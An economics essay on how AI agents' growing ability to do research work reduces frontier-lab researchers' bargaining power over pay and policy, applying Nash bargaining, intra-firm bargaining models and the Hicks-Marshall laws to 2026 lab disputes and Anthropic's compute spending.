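# How replaceable AI lab researchers are, and what that does to their bargaining power

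## What lab researchers bargain over and why replaceability matters

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their researchers are among the best-paid scientists in the world. These researchers have also gained influence over company policy, including which military contracts a lab accepts and which laws it supports. Both the pay and the influence come largely from bargaining power, the ability to get terms that the other side would refuse if it lost nothing by doing without them. A lab that could immediately replace a researcher with someone equally good would have little reason to concede anything. No lab can do that with its best people at present. But part of their job is to build systems that do research, and AI agents already carry out a growing share of the tasks that used to need a researcher.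 Labor economists have studied how demand for one kind of worker changes when something else can do the job since the nineteenth century.

### What researchers and AI agents do

Lab researchers decide which idea deserves scarce computing time, design an experiment that could show the idea to be wrong, write the code, keep the training run going and judge whether the result is real or an accident of the set-up. A good deal of this work goes into finding out whether models are safe, though most people picture it as making them more capable. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, describes the safety work in some detail.

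Tomek Korbak had looked for the root cause of a drop in "chain-of-thought monitorability" in one family of OpenAI's models. The term refers to how well an overseer can follow a model's reasoning by reading the text it produces before answering. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, during an investigation of an incident involving the company Hugging Face. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety case program. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Mikita Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

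A capable newcomer could learn some of this from published papers. Why a particular family of models behaves as it does is harder to learn that way, and much of that knowledge leaves with the researcher. Its loss is part of the replacement cost, which covers everything a lab loses when a researcher leaves, including delay, hiring and training.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step work with little human help. To test whether a change in the training data improves a small model, for example, an agent can write the code, start the run, read the error messages, fix what broke and write up the result. Human-only tasks are those an agent cannot yet do to the required standard, and there are fewer of them than there used to be. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could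 be close to automating AI research.

### Pay and policy

Pay is the familiar part of what lab researchers bargain over. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff in 2025 drove pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers also got favorable vesting schedules (the timetables on which promised shares become theirs) and wide freedom to express their opinions publicly.

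Lab staff also bargain for policy concessions, which are less familiar than pay and are changes in what the lab does, granted instead of pay. The founders of DeepMind won an early one, though they were selling a company and so had more to bargain with than any employee. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, a May 2026 essay by Garrison Lovely, recounts how they sold to Google in 2014 and turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them about twice as much. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had refused a clause guaranteeing that an independent ethics board would oversee the technology. Google accepted such a clause and promised that no military would use DeepMind's work, so the founders in effect took less money in exchange for policy concessions.

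The founders did not keep the concession they had won. The ethics board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, the company raised salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. In early 2025 Google dropped the part of its AI policy that ruled out applications likely to cause harm. Lovely concludes that promises that nobody can enforce amount to marketing, which is harsh but fits the case. Policy concessions are also less secure than money already paid, because a lab has to keep honoring a policy and may stop once the people who extracted it can no longer make trouble.

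A second difference is that a raise goes to the person who asked for it, but if a lab drops a weapons contract, every colleague who objected benefits, including those who risked nothing. Each of them therefore has some reason to let others make the threats. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it makes policy changes harder to win than raises when researchers bargain individually.

Researchers have nonetheless pressed for policy concessions on safety practice and political spending. Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies to defend open debate, collaboration with outside experts and clear internal procedures. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a second $25 million donation to a group that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress after employees criticized his support for it, as Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

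Employees have bargained over military contracts the longest, with mixed results. Google let a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, lapse in 2019 after widespread opposition from its employees, but Palantir took over the work. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work. According to Lovely, Google signed a deal for such work anyway, and the dispute helped persuade Google DeepMind's UK staff to vote for a union, with demands about ethics but not pay.

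A change that staff wanted is not necessarily a concession to them. By the definition above, bargaining power explains a change only if the lab would not have made it otherwise, which is hard to establish from outside. Curi quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who attributed the company's policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Sources close to the companies told her that executives had also adapted to a political backlash against AI and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents.

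Not every public statement by researchers is a demand on their employer. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The number of signatures is therefore some evidence of what people at the labs worry about, but little evidence of how many of them would defy management.

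### Quitting and striking

Staff who want something from a lab can threaten to quit or to stop work while still employed. These threats hurt the lab in different ways.

Quitting ends the relationship for good and leaves each side with its outside option. For the researcher this is another job, and for the lab it is whatever it can achieve with a replacement or with nobody. In an interview with Blanc (2026), *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, the tech-worker organizer JS Tan said ordinary tech employees were once in such demand that anyone treated badly could take another job, and employers responded with perks, discretion and some deference to their staff's values. Tan said this changed in 2022, when rising interest rates made employers less willing to spend and many took a harder line on employee unrest. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), another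 interview with Tan, cites AI as a particular reason for the more recent loss of power.

A threat to quit can lose its force if other employers stop hiring, even if no machine takes over the work. But demand for the best frontier researchers grew after 2022, so their position needs to be considered separately from that of software engineers in general.

Strikers stop working but keep their jobs, and both sides expect the relationship to resume. Bargaining power in a strike therefore depends mainly on the disagreement payoff, which is what each side gets while the dispute lasts. Strikers have savings or a strike fund, and the lab has whatever work continues without them. Suppose AI agents can keep a lab's planned experiments running for a month but cannot decide what to try next. The lab could sit out a short strike fairly comfortably but would still suffer badly if it permanently lost the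 people who choose its research directions. Agents may be able to replace researchers for a month well before they can replace them permanently.

Neither threat works unless the lab finds it credible, meaning that the lab expects it to be carried out if its condition is met. The usual test is whether the person making the threat would still want to carry it out when the time came.

Unvested shares are the main obstacle to a credible threat to quit. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $3 million in unvested shares by leaving, but has an offer from a rival worth $1 million more than the current job. Leaving would cost the researcher a net $2 million. The lab knows the vesting schedule, so it will doubt the threat unless it thinks the researcher cares enough about the disputed policy to give up that much. Most of that doubt goes away if the rival offers to compensate the researcher for the lost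 shares. A contributor to *what if ai safety employees unionised*, a LessWrong thread, found it hard to imagine a large fraction of lab employees giving up their unvested stock.

Another contributor to the thread replied that resigning removes all of a person's bargaining power with the old employer, and called it "a nuclear bomb sort of strategy". This is right about the individual, whose power comes from the threat to leave and ends once they do. It may be too strong about the group, because colleagues who stay can still threaten to leave. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who were still there endorsed his concerns, according to Curi.

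A credible threat gives researchers leverage only if carrying it out would hurt the lab. A lab may be certain that someone will quit and not mind. Replaceability mostly affects how much the threatened act would hurt, but it can also affect credibility. If rival labs come to rely on agents too, the outside offers that made quitting plausible will become scarcer.

### Substitutes, complements and elasticity

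How much AI agents reduce the harm depends on whether they are substitutes for researchers or complements to them in producing research. Substitutes can stand in for each other, as butter and margarine do in a cake. Complements need each other. For example, a removal firm that buys a second van without hiring a second driver can't move any more furniture.

Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between these, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It expresses how strongly the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes:

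σ = (percentage fall in the quantity of A used relative to B) ÷ (percentage rise in the price of A relative to B)

A household heats with both gas and firewood. If gas becomes 10% more expensive relative to wood and the household cuts its use of gas relative to wood by 20%, its σ is 2, and its spending on gas relative to wood falls. A household whose stove makes switching harder might cut relative gas use by only 5%. Its σ would be 0.5, and its relative spending on gas would rise. When σ is 1, the drop in relative use cancels the rise in relative price, so relative spending stays the same. Inputs with a σ above 1 count as substitutes and those with a σ below 1 as complements.

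For a lab, the price change goes the other way, since agents' work gets cheaper. If σ between agents and researchers is above 1, a growing share of the research budget goes to agents. If it is below 1, a growing share goes to researchers, even though agents are doing more of the work than before. There is no reason to expect σ to be the same for all research work or to stay constant over time. An agent might fully replace a person at writing code while making the person who picks the experiments more valuable, because there are far more experiments to pick from.

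### Scarcity now, automation later

Scott Alexander argued in "AI Company Employees Should Unionize" (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) that skilled researchers are so scarce that a lab will want to negotiate with them. Reported pay supports the claim of scarcity, at least for top researchers. Curi says the best researchers are in extraordinarily short supply, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top talent.

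Most members of a union, however, would not command hundreds of millions of dollars in pay. A lab might be able to replace any one of its mid-ranking researchers within a few months but not two hundred of them at once, because there are not two hundred available people with the right experience. That shortage does not help a researcher who bargains alone, which is a reason to organize.

Scarcity also does not guarantee that a lab will give way. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni over an alleged mishandling of sensitive information (they deny being the source of a press leak), although people with their experience are presumably hard to find. In both cases management accepted having to replace people, perhaps because it thought tolerating the conduct would be worse.

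Lovely accepts that researchers are irreplaceable for now but asks how long this can last, since they are trying to build AI that can fully automate AI research and development. If they succeed, companies will be able to replace their most expensive and least replaceable workers with computer chips. The researchers would then lose their leverage, and other workers would lose theirs afterward, so Lovely urges researchers to think carefully about how to use their leverage in the meantime. He had heard growing talk that full automation might arrive in 2026 but expected it to take longer.

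Lovely also thinks staff leverage is limited even at its strongest. He thinks staff have a lot of influence over whether their employer signs a contract with the Pentagon, but he does not expect them to divert the company from automating research. This makes sense because a lab will give up a contract if it values the contract less than the people it would otherwise lose, and labs value automated research more than almost anything else they could own.

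Alexander's claim and Lovely's can both be true, since they apply to different dates. Researchers may be able to get a lab to negotiate in 2026 but have no leverage some years later. Lovely's title claims more about the years in between than his argument supports. Full automation would end the leverage, but that doesn't mean the decline will start soon. If researchers lose power with each task that agents take over, their power may be near its peak or already past it. If their power holds or even grows for as long as only humans can do some essential tasks, it would peak late and fall abruptly.

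## How replacement cost sets the terms of a bargain

Whether researchers lose their leverage gradually or all at once depends on how each new ability of AI agents changes the terms a lab will accept. Bargaining theory can help work this out, starting with what each side would have without a deal, which is also what agents affect most directly.

### Splitting what agreement adds

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. Take each side's disagreement payoff and subtract both from what the two sides can produce together. The remainder is the surplus, the amount that agreement adds. Each side then gets its own disagreement payoff plus a share of the surplus. For a lab's staff:

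staff's terms = staff's disagreement payoff + share × (joint output − both disagreement payoffs)

Nash arrived at equal shares by assuming that neither side has any advantage beyond its disagreement payoff. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) offers an explanation of why two hostile parties would reach this split without an arbitrator. It analyzes two models in which the sides take turns making offers. In one, they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other, because talks may break down. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome in both models approaches Nash's split.

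Suppose a lab and its research staff together produce output worth 100 a month. During a stoppage, the staff get 10 a month from savings and a strike fund, and the lab gets nothing. Agreement adds 90 to their combined income, so if they split that gain equally, the staff settle for 10 + 45 = 55. Now suppose AI agents can produce output worth 60 a month during a stoppage, after running costs. Agreement then adds only 30, and the staff settle for 10 + 15 = 25. The staff are as productive as before, but they get less because the lab now loses less during a stoppage.

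| Case | Joint output | Staff in a stoppage | Lab in a stoppage | Agreement adds | Staff settle for | Lab keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |
| Agents keep 60 going | 100 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| As above, with a larger strike fund | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Agents keep 60 going and also raise joint output | 160 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 55 | 105 |

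Each extra unit that agents can produce in a stoppage reduces what the staff get by half a unit, and each extra unit in the strike fund raises it by half a unit. The last row matters most for the longer run. If agents add as much to what the lab and staff produce together as to what the lab can produce alone, the staff still get 55, but that is a smaller share of the total.

### Why a strike and a quit work differently

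A researcher's best job offer is usually the wrong figure to use as the disagreement payoff in the formula, though much economic modeling has used it. *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain* (Hall and Milgrom, 2007) explains why this is a mistake, using a distinction taken from Binmore and colleagues.

Hall and Milgrom illustrate this with a pay dispute between General Motors and the United Auto Workers. The union builds up a strike fund and the company builds up inventories, because each wants to reduce its own losses from a delay. Neither side seriously considers ending the relationship, because the workers would do better to take a lower wage than to quit, and GM would do better to pay more than to replace them. Both sides know this, so a threat to walk away for good is not credible and should not affect the wage. Hall and Milgrom accept the surprising implication that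 a law raising GM's cost of discharging its workforce during a stoppage would have no effect on the wage.

So a strike affects the bargain through the disagreement payoff, while quitting affects it through the outside option, which matters only if it beats the deal on offer. In the earlier example, staff settle for 25 once agents can keep 60 of the output going. A rival's offer worth 20 a month would not change that settlement, because they would not take it. If the offer were worth 40, they would leave unless the lab matched it.

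Whether the lab matches a rival's offer depends on replacement cost. Suppose replacements would work for 25 a month, and the cost of replacing the present staff, spread over time, adds 40 a month. The lab would then pay up to 65 to keep its staff, so it matches the rival's offer of 40. If agents reduced the replacement cost to 10, the lab would pay no more than 35 and would let the staff go. The rival's offer sets the least the staff will accept, and replacements' pay plus the replacement cost sets the most the lab will pay. Lowering that maximum would have hurt the staff even before agents could do any of the work during a stoppage, because the staff would have settled for 35 instead of 55.

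This account of outside options has some experimental support. The conventional method treats outside options as disagreement payoffs. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested that method against the prediction that outside options are irrelevant unless someone would take them, and the prediction performed well. A laboratory game leaves out most of what happens in a workplace, but the result suggests that people don't get better terms merely because they have somewhere else to go.

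Hall and Milgrom give outside options a limited role. In their model, the job may disappear while the two sides are still talking, and the worker then has to return to the job market. The more likely this is, the more the outside option matters. They set the probability at 0.55 percent a day to make the model reproduce observed swings in unemployment, so the figure is no guide to negotiations at an AI lab. Talks are much more likely to end in a departure if a researcher has a rival offer that expires within days.

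A better offer already in hand also makes the outcome harder to predict. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a worker who takes such an offer to the current employer. If both sides are patient enough, any wage between the offer and the entire net surplus can result, and sometimes the worker leaves. So for the researchers whom rivals pursue hardest, theory gives a lower bound on pay but doesn't predict a specific figure.

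### When a lab gives way on policy

Two sides can split the difference over pay. Many policy disputes have no such midpoint, since a lab either signs a military contract or doesn't. The lab's decision then comes down to a comparison. It concedes when

cost of the concession < probability that staff carry out the threat × loss if they do

Suppose a contract is worth $20 million to a lab, and thirty researchers threaten to quit over it. The lab expects to lose $400 million if they leave and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will. The expected loss is $40 million, so the lab gives up the contract. The researchers then demand that the lab stop trying to automate research, an effort it values at $5 billion. The lab refuses, and would refuse even if it were certain they would quit, because $400 million is far less than $5 billion. Lovely expected this pattern, in which labs concede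 small demands and refuse large ones.

A threat to leave works only if the lab thinks the probability that staff will carry it out is at least the cost of the concession divided by the loss from their departure. For the contract, that minimum is 5 percent. If agents reduced the loss from the thirty departures to $100 million, the minimum would rise to 20 percent, and a threat that the lab thought 10 percent likely to be carried out would fail. So as agents improve, expensive concessions are the first that staff can no longer win, and they can keep winning cheap ones for some time.

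The rule should count only departures that the concession would prevent, because a lab gains nothing by conceding to people who will leave anyway. The cost of conceding should also include the further demands that a concession encourages. And a lab can often persuade people to stay by raising their pay instead. If $15 million in raises would persuade the thirty to stay, the lab will pay that and keep its $20 million contract. Google's raises at DeepMind in 2017 worked in a similar way. Researchers can therefore win a policy concession only if the lab can't keep them for less by raising their pay.

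### Bargaining one at a time

The staff in these examples bargain as a group, but most lab researchers negotiate alone. The lab's loss if one of them leaves depends on which researchers remain.

*Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) models a firm that bargains with each employee separately and cannot commit to future wages or employment. Either side can renegotiate pay before production starts, and the firm has no time to train anyone new. If an employee leaves, the firm loses that person's output and must also renegotiate with the remaining employees, who may now be harder to do without.

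Stole and Zwiebel's *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993), the working paper behind the article, illustrates the effect with an example. One employee produces 6, two together produce 7, and anyone can earn 2 elsewhere. In this model a failed negotiation ends the job, so the employee's disagreement payoff is 2. A lone employee therefore creates a surplus of 4 (6 minus 2) and splits it equally with the firm. The employee earns 4, which is the outside wage of 2 plus half the surplus, and the firm keeps 2.

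A second employee is worth hiring mainly as a spare, since that person would add only 1 to output, less than they could earn elsewhere. With two employees, the wage falls to 7/3, about 2.33, and the firm's profit rises to the same amount. If one of them left, the firm's profit would fall back to 2, so agreement with each employee is worth only 1/3 to the firm. It is worth the same 1/3 to the employee, who could earn 2 elsewhere.

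A firm that can hire freely will keep adding people until their pay is close to what they could earn elsewhere. Labs can't do this with top researchers, because there are too few of them. Osborne argues in *Capitalist-Worker Conflict* that hiring all the available workers also weakens an employer's bargaining position, since nobody is left to replace them if they strike.

Agents solve both problems for a lab. It can run as many as its computing capacity allows, and they remain available during a dispute. Suppose the firm in Stole and Zwiebel's example has an agent instead of the second employee. The agent adds nothing while the first employee is at work but could produce 3 alone, so the employee's wage falls from 4 to 2.5. Measuring only what the agent contributes on an ordinary day would miss this effect.

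The model assumes that the firm cannot find a replacement in time, which is reasonable for a training run that ends next month but less so for a dispute that lasts a year. Wolinsky's *A Theory of the Firm with Non‐binding Employment Contracts* (2000) examines a continuing relationship in which the firm gets opportunities to replace workers. Individual workers there still have some bargaining power without a union.

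### Joining forces or bargaining apart

Whether researchers gain by bargaining together depends on how each one's work affects the value of the others' work. In an example from Stole and Zwiebel's working paper, two employees together produce 6, and neither could earn anything elsewhere. If they form a union, it splits the 6 equally with the firm, so the two employees get 3 between them.

Suppose either employee could produce 4 alone, so that the second adds only 2 to bring output to 6. If they bargain separately, they get 8/3 between them, which is less than the 3 they would get as a union. Each can threaten to withdraw only 2, because the other would keep working, whereas a union can withdraw all 6. Now suppose either could produce only 2 alone, so that the second adds 4. If they bargain separately, they get 10/3 between them, which is more than the union's 3, because each can now threaten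 to withdraw 4. Their separate threats add up to 8, while a union could withdraw only 6.

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, studied two groups of workers who decide, before they bargain with a firm, whether to organize jointly or separately. In their model, the groups organize jointly if they are substitutes and separately if they are complements. They are substitutes if one group adds less when the other is at work, and complements if it adds more, which is related to σ but not the same. *Multi-union Bargaining* finds the same pattern in a model where two unions bargain with a single firm in sequence.

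Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, doubt that substitutable groups of workers generally do better by bargaining together. In their model, employers and unions bargain over the number of jobs as well as pay, and at least one group does better with its own union, even if the groups are substitutes. A joint union moderates its demands because more for one group leaves less for the other, and one group may get no more than the competitive wage. They cite German pilots, physicians and train drivers, who all broke away to negotiate for themselves.

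Researchers at a lab who could cover for each other have good reason to negotiate together. A few specialists whose absence would stop every training run might get more pay by negotiating separately. They have less reason to do so over policy, because there is no larger share to hold out for.

A union can deal with human substitutes by recruiting them, but it can't recruit AI agents, which belong to the lab. As agents come to do the same work as researchers, even a union of every researcher is in a weak bargaining position, because the lab can use agents instead.

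### What patents reveal about replacement cost

The best evidence that pay depends on replaceability comes from firms much smaller than any frontier lab. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used US tax records to follow first-time patent applicants, comparing firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose applications it initially rejected. These decisions were hard to predict from the firms' characteristics, so the patent itself probably explains most of the later difference in pay between the two groups.

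A valuable patent raised the surplus (workers' earnings plus profits before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker a year. Workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar. Those who had been at the firm since it applied for the patent received about 61 cents, though that estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 21 cents to at least a dollar. Long-standing staff who had never appeared on a patent also received about 48 cents. New hires got no detectable increase.

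That last result is awkward for Nash's rule. If an employer and a recruit split the surplus at the time of hiring, recruits to a firm with a valuable new patent should earn more, and Kline and colleagues list Hall and Milgrom's model among those that predict this. In their own model, a firm can't readily substitute a new hire for an experienced employee and pays the experienced one extra to stay:

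premium over a new hire's pay = share captured × replacement cost

Experienced staff earn a premium over new hires equal to a share of what it would cost to replace them, so the premium is zero if replacing them costs nothing. That share is larger when people's decisions to stay depend more on pay. Kline and colleagues estimate that experienced staff capture about 73 percent of their replacement cost, and that replacing one costs roughly as much as a new hire earns in a year. Their pay was therefore about three-quarters of the way from a new hire's pay to the most the firm would have paid to keep them.

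These two figures are less certain than the 29 cents because Kline and colleagues did not observe replacement cost directly. They inferred the 73 percent from how strongly higher pay kept people from leaving. They then estimated replacement cost from the pay gap between staff with four or more years of tenure, who earned about $79,000, and recent hires, who earned about $43,500. Using that estimate to prove that replacement cost causes the gap would be circular.

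Two other findings provide better support. Retention rose most among the groups whose pay rose most, as expected if firms were paying to keep people they would struggle to replace. And people who left had no detectable pay gain afterward, so the raises probably did not reflect talent that other employers had just discovered.

The median firm in the study had 17 workers, and the model is about keeping people from quitting, so it doesn't apply directly to strikes. The labs also differ from these firms because they bid against each other for new staff. Workers at the patent firms seem to have become hard to replace by working there, whereas a famous researcher is already scarce when hired. Such a researcher can use both a rival's offer and the lab's replacement cost to bargain, though that cost may take time to build up.

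### Loyalty, fairness and reputation

Real disputes also depend on loyalty, fairness and reputation, and the model can account for much of their influence by counting them among the payoffs. Loyalty to colleagues makes a researcher less likely to leave, which lowers the probability in the concession rule, though loyalty to a mission can raise it if the lab is about to abandon that mission. Reputation can weigh for or against conceding, since a lab that gives way may invite further demands and a lab that fires protesters may put off future recruits.

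The example can include fairness as a minimum share that staff will accept. Staff who used to get 55 may find 25 insulting. If they would rather strike than accept less than 35, the lab will pay 35, because keeping 65 is better than the 60 it would get in a stoppage. If they insist on 55, the lab will let them strike, because agreeing would leave it only 45. A sense of fairness can therefore raise the staff's share, but not above 40, and that limit falls as agents improve.

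Hall and Milgrom's model does not explain why strikes happen, because in it both sides foresee how the talks would go and reach agreement at once. The usual explanation is that each side is unsure how much a delay would hurt the other. Such uncertainty is especially likely at AI labs, because management and staff may sincerely disagree about how much AI agents could do unaided, and it might take a stoppage to find out.

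A bargaining model that can explain any outcome by adding a motive afterward predicts nothing, and Kline and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Among staff who stayed, men's earnings rose about 2.9 times as much as women's after a valuable patent. Their model could explain the gap if women receive worse outside offers or if the jobs women hold are cheaper to refill. The retention data gave little support to the first explanation. The second is possible, since women made up only 11.5 percent of the best-paid quarter of staff at the average firm, but Kline and colleagues did not separately measure the cost of replacing men and women, and simple unfairness would have produced the same pay figures.

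## The Hicks-Marshall laws applied to research staff

If researchers win a raise, the lab can hire fewer of them and get more of the work done in other ways, which limits how much they can safely ask for. The wage elasticity of demand for labor measures this response as the percentage fall in employment that follows a 1 percent rise in wages.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and they win a 10 percent raise. If the wage elasticity of demand is 0.5, the lab ends up with about 95 researchers and spends 4.5 percent more on their pay. If it is 2, the lab ends up with about 80 and spends 12 percent less. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is below 1, where a raise increases the group's total pay, and elastic when it is above 1, where a raise reduces it.

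The textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities* concludes that, other things being equal, unions win bigger raises where labor demand is inelastic. Its example of a union in a weak position is the New York City garment workers' union. Shoppers can buy foreign clothes, and employers can use lower-paid nonunion workers in the South or abroad, so the union's wage demands have historically been moderate.

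### The four laws and their formulas

Alfred Marshall worked out what makes demand for labor elastic in his *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, and John Hicks gave the conditions a mathematical form in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Demand for labor is a derived demand, meaning that it exists only because people want what the labor helps to produce. According to the Hicks-Marshall laws, demand for a group of workers is more elastic when:

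- customers buy much less of the product if its price rises
- the employer can easily substitute other inputs for the workers
- suppliers can provide more of those other inputs without charging much more
- the workers account for a large share of total cost

A raise reduces employment in two ways. The employer switches to other inputs, which is the substitution effect. It also charges customers more, so they buy less and it needs less of every input, which is the scale effect. In the simplest case, the employer passes on the whole cost and can buy any amount of the other input at the going price. Angrist's *Labor Demand* (2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the combined effect for that case:

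wage elasticity = (1 − s)σ + sη

Here s is the workers' share of costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them and the other input. The price elasticity of demand for the product, η (eta), is the percentage fall in sales when its price rises by 1 percent. The substitution effect is (1 − s)σ and the scale effect is sη. If researchers account for 20 percent of costs, a 10 percent raise adds 2 percent to the price, and sales fall by 2η percent.

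Hicks's fuller version allows for the possibility that the other input gets more expensive as the employer buys more of it. It adds e, the percentage increase in the supply of that input when its price rises by 1 percent:

wage elasticity = [σ(η + e) + s·e(η − σ)] ÷ [η + e − s(η − σ)]

When e is very large, this reduces to the simple formula.

Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, found that Hicks's derivation wrongly treats the workers' cost share, s, as constant. The share is constant only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. Otherwise it changes with relative prices and depends on σ itself. When they let s vary, the law that easier substitution makes demand for workers more elastic no longer holds in every case. For example, suppose the elasticity of product demand, η, is 5 and a rise in σ from 0.5 to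 1 cuts s from 0.45 to 0.20. The wage elasticity of demand for workers then falls from about 2.5 to 1.8.

The correction matters most when predicting how demand will change as technology changes. At a measured cost share, the formula gives the same answer with or without the correction.

### Demand for a lab's models

Customers cut back more when one company raises its price than when the whole industry does. *Labor Demand Elasticities* uses carpets as an example. Buyers who find one company's carpet too expensive can choose another's, but if all carpet becomes more expensive, the closest substitutes are wood, ceramic and vinyl floors.

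Frontier labs resemble the individual carpet makers. Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends mainly on how much customers use and that long-term contracts do not cover much of it, so customers can leave quickly (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). Its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this was largely because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's had improved. Quality seems to have mattered more than price, but customers who compare models so closely would probably notice a price rise too.

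A raise at one lab tends to eliminate more jobs than the same raise at every lab, because labs don't lose customers to each other when all their costs rise together. This gives researchers a reason to organize across companies.

At present, two things weaken the link between researchers' pay and the price of models. The market is growing so fast that a lab could absorb a raise by hiring more slowly, without dismissing anyone. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, 3.5 times its level at the start of the year. Labs can also pay for a raise with investors' money instead of charging customers more. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

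Researchers also differ from carpet weavers because the lab uses their work to build better models instead of selling it directly. For research staff, η is therefore better understood as the percentage by which a lab cuts the amount of research it does when research becomes 1 percent more expensive. A lab with a fixed research budget has an η of 1, because it spends the same amount and gets proportionately less research.

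A lab that fears falling behind might cut back less than that and find the money elsewhere. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this will not give up much research to save on salaries. So η could be high for a lab's models and low for its research. The examples below use η = 1, the value for a fixed budget.

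### Substitutes for researchers

For most workers, substitution is fairly limited. *Labor Demand Elasticities* gives an average substitution effect of 0.45 across 32 studies of ordinary industries. Adding the scale effect brings the long-run wage elasticity to roughly 1, so a 10 percent raise eventually reduces employment by about 10 percent.

A lab can replace a researcher with another researcher, an AI agent, or more computing power (compute). Compute may do a researcher's job when it runs an agent, but it makes researchers more productive when it runs their experiments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of the company's research compute in one week of July. People presumably still led most of the work that used the rest.

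Agents' share of the work has probably risen since then. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites Anthropic's filing on the company's use of its own Claude models. The monthly value of that use, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it exceeded the company's monthly personnel expense, excluding stock. Neely points out that Anthropic does not pay itself retail prices, so the comparison overstates what agents cost it. The comparison also doesn't show how much of this work people would otherwise have done, and some of it may never have been worth a researcher's time.

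Published estimates of σ for AI labs fall on both sides of 1. The examples below therefore use σ = 0.3 for a lab where researchers and compute mostly have to be used together, and σ = 2.6 for a lab where compute can readily replace researchers.

The correct value may change over time. Angrist used interruptions to the supply of Palestinian workers during the Intifada to estimate Israeli employers' demand for them. Demand was surprisingly inelastic in the 1980s and 1990s, which gave the workers potential market power, but he adds that this did not last.

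### The supply of chips and agents

A lab that wants to replace researchers with agents needs chips to run them on, and global capacity is growing quickly. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing three- to fourfold a year, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

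The e in Hicks's formula measures how much more compute a lab can get by offering a higher price. Even when supply is growing fast, a higher price may get a lab very little more if other buyers want the new chips just as badly. According to Epoch AI, demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, though the two figures are hard to compare directly. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described an industry that could not buy enough compute to meet demand even at record levels of investment.

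The supply of compute is less elastic when a lab needs it quickly. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. It plans to replace this short-term compute with cheaper capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's total purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

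A single lab can also get more compute more easily than the industry as a whole can. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs, so one lab can outbid some of those users even if the total supply is fixed. Lack of money may not prevent this, since Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

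By Hicks's formula, a shortage of chips protects researchers only slightly. Suppose σ is 2.6, η is 1 and researchers account for 20 percent of research costs. The wage elasticity is 2.28 if the lab can buy unlimited compute at a constant price, and 1.97 if it can get no extra compute at any price. With a cost share of 5 percent, the two figures are 2.52 and 2.41.

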